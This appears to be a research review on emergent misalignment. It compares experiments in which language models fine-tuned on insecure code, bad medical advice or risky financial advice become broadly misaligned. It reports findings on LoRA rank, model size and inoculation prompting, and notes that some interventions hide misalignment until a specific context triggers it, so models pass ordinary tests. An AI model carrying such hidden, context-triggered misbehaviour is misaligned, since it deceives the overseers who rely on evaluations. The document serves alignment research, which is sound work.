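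Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. A run that had learned the narrow lesson should have fitted the training data at least as well as another run while behaving better on other questions. The differences they found shrank as they collected more answers, so they had no good evidence of such a run. This is consistent with the claim that the narrow lesson is hard to reach, although all the runs may have ended at the same solution.

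### Giving the narrow lesson more room

The choice of fine-tuning method can change which lesson a model learns. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a 5,000 × 5,000 weight matrix, the addition is the product of a 5,000 × r matrix and an r × 5,000 matrix, where r is the rank. LoRA trains 10,000 numbers for this matrix at rank 1 and 640,000 at rank 64, while full fine-tuning changes all 25 million.

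Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code at four ranks.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned answers to general questions | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% | 93% |

As the LoRA rank rose, the model learned less of the broad lesson and, somewhat unevenly, more of the narrow one. In a separate comparison, 0.34% of answers were misaligned after full fine-tuning, compared with 3.41% after LoRA at rank 32. The rate for full fine-tuning stayed close to zero in four repetitions with different random seeds.

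Their explanation is that a low-rank update has too little room to build a mechanism for insecure code alone, so it uses a direction that already exists. In the earlier calculation, the 25-bit mechanism kept its advantage once the 30-bit one became available, but here more room was enough for the narrow lesson to win. The narrow mechanism may fit the data better, or the broad lesson may not be the simpler one for full fine-tuning.

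Drake and Eberstadt also repeated full fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the weights, λ‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ₀ is the original weights and θ the new ones. If the broad lesson is more efficient, in that it lowers the loss with a smaller change to the weights, a strong penalty should favour it. Instead, raising λ from 0 to 0.01 removed the narrow lesson without replacing it with the broad one. The rate of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero, while general misalignment rose only from 0.12% to 1.12%, or from one answer in 800 to nine.

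They conclude that the structure of the update matters more than its size. They ran this test only once, on insecure code, whereas Soligo and colleagues used openly harmful text, so both results can be right. Still, the test shows that a small weight change does not always favour the broad lesson.

Extra room didn't help with bad medical advice, as about 22% of the model's general answers were misaligned after full fine-tuning on it, compared with 1% after training on good medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code lies further from general misbehaviour in the model's internal representation. If so, a model with enough room can learn to write insecure code without learning to misbehave generally, while learning to give harmful medical advice already takes it most of the way to general misbehaviour.

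### Measuring whether the loss favours the broad lesson

Drake and Eberstadt also measured how the training loss changed when they pushed a model along the direction associated with misaligned answers. Before fine-tuning, the slope was −0.52 on insecure code, so a push in that direction made the insecure answers easier to predict. The slope for a random direction was about zero. On secure code, the slope along the misaligned direction was −0.37, so most of the effect does not come from the security flaws.

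They then measured the slope after full fine-tuning on four datasets. A steep slope means the trained model relies on the direction to fit its data. The table also shows how openly harmful each dataset was, rated out of 100.

| Training data | Openly harmful | Steepness of slope | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports | 66.1 | 0.106 | 6.4% |
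| Risky finance | 53.1 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 0.150 | 21.7% |

The slope ranks the four datasets correctly, unlike the harm rating. A random ordering of four items would be correct one time in 24, so this result is only suggestive. The slope can also only be measured after fine-tuning, which limits its use as a forecast. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that a geometric score computed on the model before fine-tuning failed to rank the datasets correctly.

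The direction affects behaviour. Removing it from the model trained on medical advice cut the rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. But when Drake and Eberstadt pushed a 7-billion-parameter model away from the direction during training on the same data, the rate rose from about 24% to 50%, while pushes in random directions kept it below 20%. They think the optimiser compensated by relying more heavily on the direction.

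### Which lesson comes first

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training on insecure code and found that the models learned the narrow coding task before the broad lesson, which suggests that the broad lesson is not easier in every sense. On average, a model had learned 93% of the coding task by the last copy that showed no significant general misalignment. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill.

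They could detect misalignment only once it was statistically significant, so a smaller drift may have begun earlier. Their result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the model simply learns whichever lesson is easier. The model might reach the narrow solution sooner and then move towards the broad one with further training, which would be consistent with the broad solution's greater stability.

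The order was different for medical advice. General misalignment appeared when models had learned 39% of the task on average, and stopping training early never avoided it while keeping 90% of the skill. But some of the benchmark's questions are about people's safety, so a model trained to give reckless medical advice would do badly on them even if it had learned a fairly narrow lesson.

### How broad the broad lesson is

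These models tend to give worse answers to questions that are closer to their training data, so "behave badly everywhere" is too strong a description of what they learn. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used each model before fine-tuning to measure how far the internal representation of each test question lay from the average of the training questions. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the answers was −0.73.

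Another experiment changed the format of the training data but kept the content the same. For example, medical advice became computer functions that return bad advice, and insecure code became advice about programming. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. The models had therefore learned something between the narrow and broad lessons, closer to "behave badly when a request resembles the training examples".

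Li and colleagues take this as evidence against the popular explanation that the model adopts an evil persona. When they instructed models to be evil, distance from the training data had no consistent effect on how harmful the answers were. They also found that the internal direction for misalignment can differ between models. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing that model's own direction cut misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction taken from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

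*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes another explanation, that fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment. But Drake and Eberstadt found that training on secure code and training on insecure code moved their instruction-trained models back towards the original pretrained model by similar amounts, and only LoRA training on insecure code made them misbehave. Erosion alone therefore doesn't explain the misbehaviour in their models.

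Domingues and colleagues trained each of eight models on 13 datasets, then tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Control models, trained on the same requests with good answers, showed almost no effect. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour often misbehaved in very different ways, so a single rate of "broad misalignment" can cover several different lessons. Comparing one narrow solution with one broad solution leaves most of these lessons out.

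### The effect of model size

Schreiber and Goldstein compared the widest range of model sizes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, which had 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on secure and insecure code. Each model then completed 240 unfinished sentences, and another model scored the results from 0 to 10. The researchers subtracted the insecure version's score from the secure version's, which removes any damage that fine-tuning on code does by itself.

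Only two of the open models became clearly misaligned in both runs, and they were among the largest: DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, which lost 3.1 and 4.4 points, and Qwen3-235B, which lost 1.0 and 1.2. Three others became clearly misaligned in one of the two runs. The correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice. Models above 200 billion parameters account for most of the correlation for code. The models also come from several families, and the size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate.

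Drake and Eberstadt compare models of different sizes from one family. Low-rank training on insecure code produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers at 32 billion parameters, but no more than about 2% at 7 and 14 billion. The loss slope is consistent with this, since at 7 billion parameters the misalignment direction helped the model fit insecure code no more than a random direction did. Size made little difference with full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, where the 7-billion-parameter model was about as misaligned as the 32-billion-parameter one.

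Other results conflict with this. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Dickson and colleagues of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in which larger models were somewhat less misaligned, although the trend was not statistically significant. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between size and susceptibility in their eight models. The evidence that larger models learn broader lessons is therefore strongest for very large models and for insecure code, and weak elsewhere.

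People use "capacity" for both the size of the pretrained model and the size of the fine-tuning update, and these experiments separate the two. In Qwen2.5, increasing the model's size made the broad lesson from insecure code more likely, while increasing the size of the update to the same model made it less likely. A larger pretrained model may already have more behaviours that a small update can activate, and a larger update gives training more room to build something specific.

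### When a broad lesson helps

Designers often rely on broad generalisation, for example when a model trained to follow instructions in English also follows them in other languages. The same tendency could lead a model to behave well in situations its training examples don't cover, or limit the harm from bad examples if designers present them differently.

The educational control in Betley's experiment had already suggested the second possibility. Daniel Tan and colleagues turned it into a method called inoculation prompting, which adds text requesting or explaining the unwanted behaviour to the training examples. Drake and Eberstadt used it to describe the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had requested. General misalignment fell from 4.75% to zero, and the share of answers that were coherent code rose from 65% to 87%.

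With the new text, a different lesson has a short description. A helpful assistant already does legitimate exercises when a user asks for them, so fitting the examples requires little or no change in the model's general behaviour. The preference for a small change now favours the model's existing behaviour instead of general misbehaviour.

Inoculation may protect only partially against misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein report that it reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, but that targeted prompts could bring much of it back. Domingues and colleagues note a similar finding by Jan Dubiński and colleagues, that some interventions hide misalignment until a particular context triggers it. A model that has learned to behave badly only in that context would do well on ordinary tests.

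There is less evidence about the spread of good conduct. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on bad and good financial advice. After the bad advice had made the model misbehave on unrelated questions, about 40 examples of good advice seemed enough to reverse this, and the model then resisted further bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

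Data that people consider good don't always have a good effect either. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The lowest-rated answers made the models' general behaviour worse, and the highest-rated ones did too, though less so. Most models already behave well on ordinary questions before fine-tuning, so tests like these detect harm much more easily than improvement.

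A bias towards broad lessons can therefore make a model more or less likely to do what its designers want. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that the simpler solution may be the less aligned one, and fine-tuning on insecure code without an explanation seems to be such a case. Adding an explanation makes the intended behaviour the smaller change. If larger models do contain more behaviours that a small change can switch on, scaling up could make both good and bad lessons generalise more broadly, and the choice of fine-tuning data and what the model learned in pretraining would matter more.
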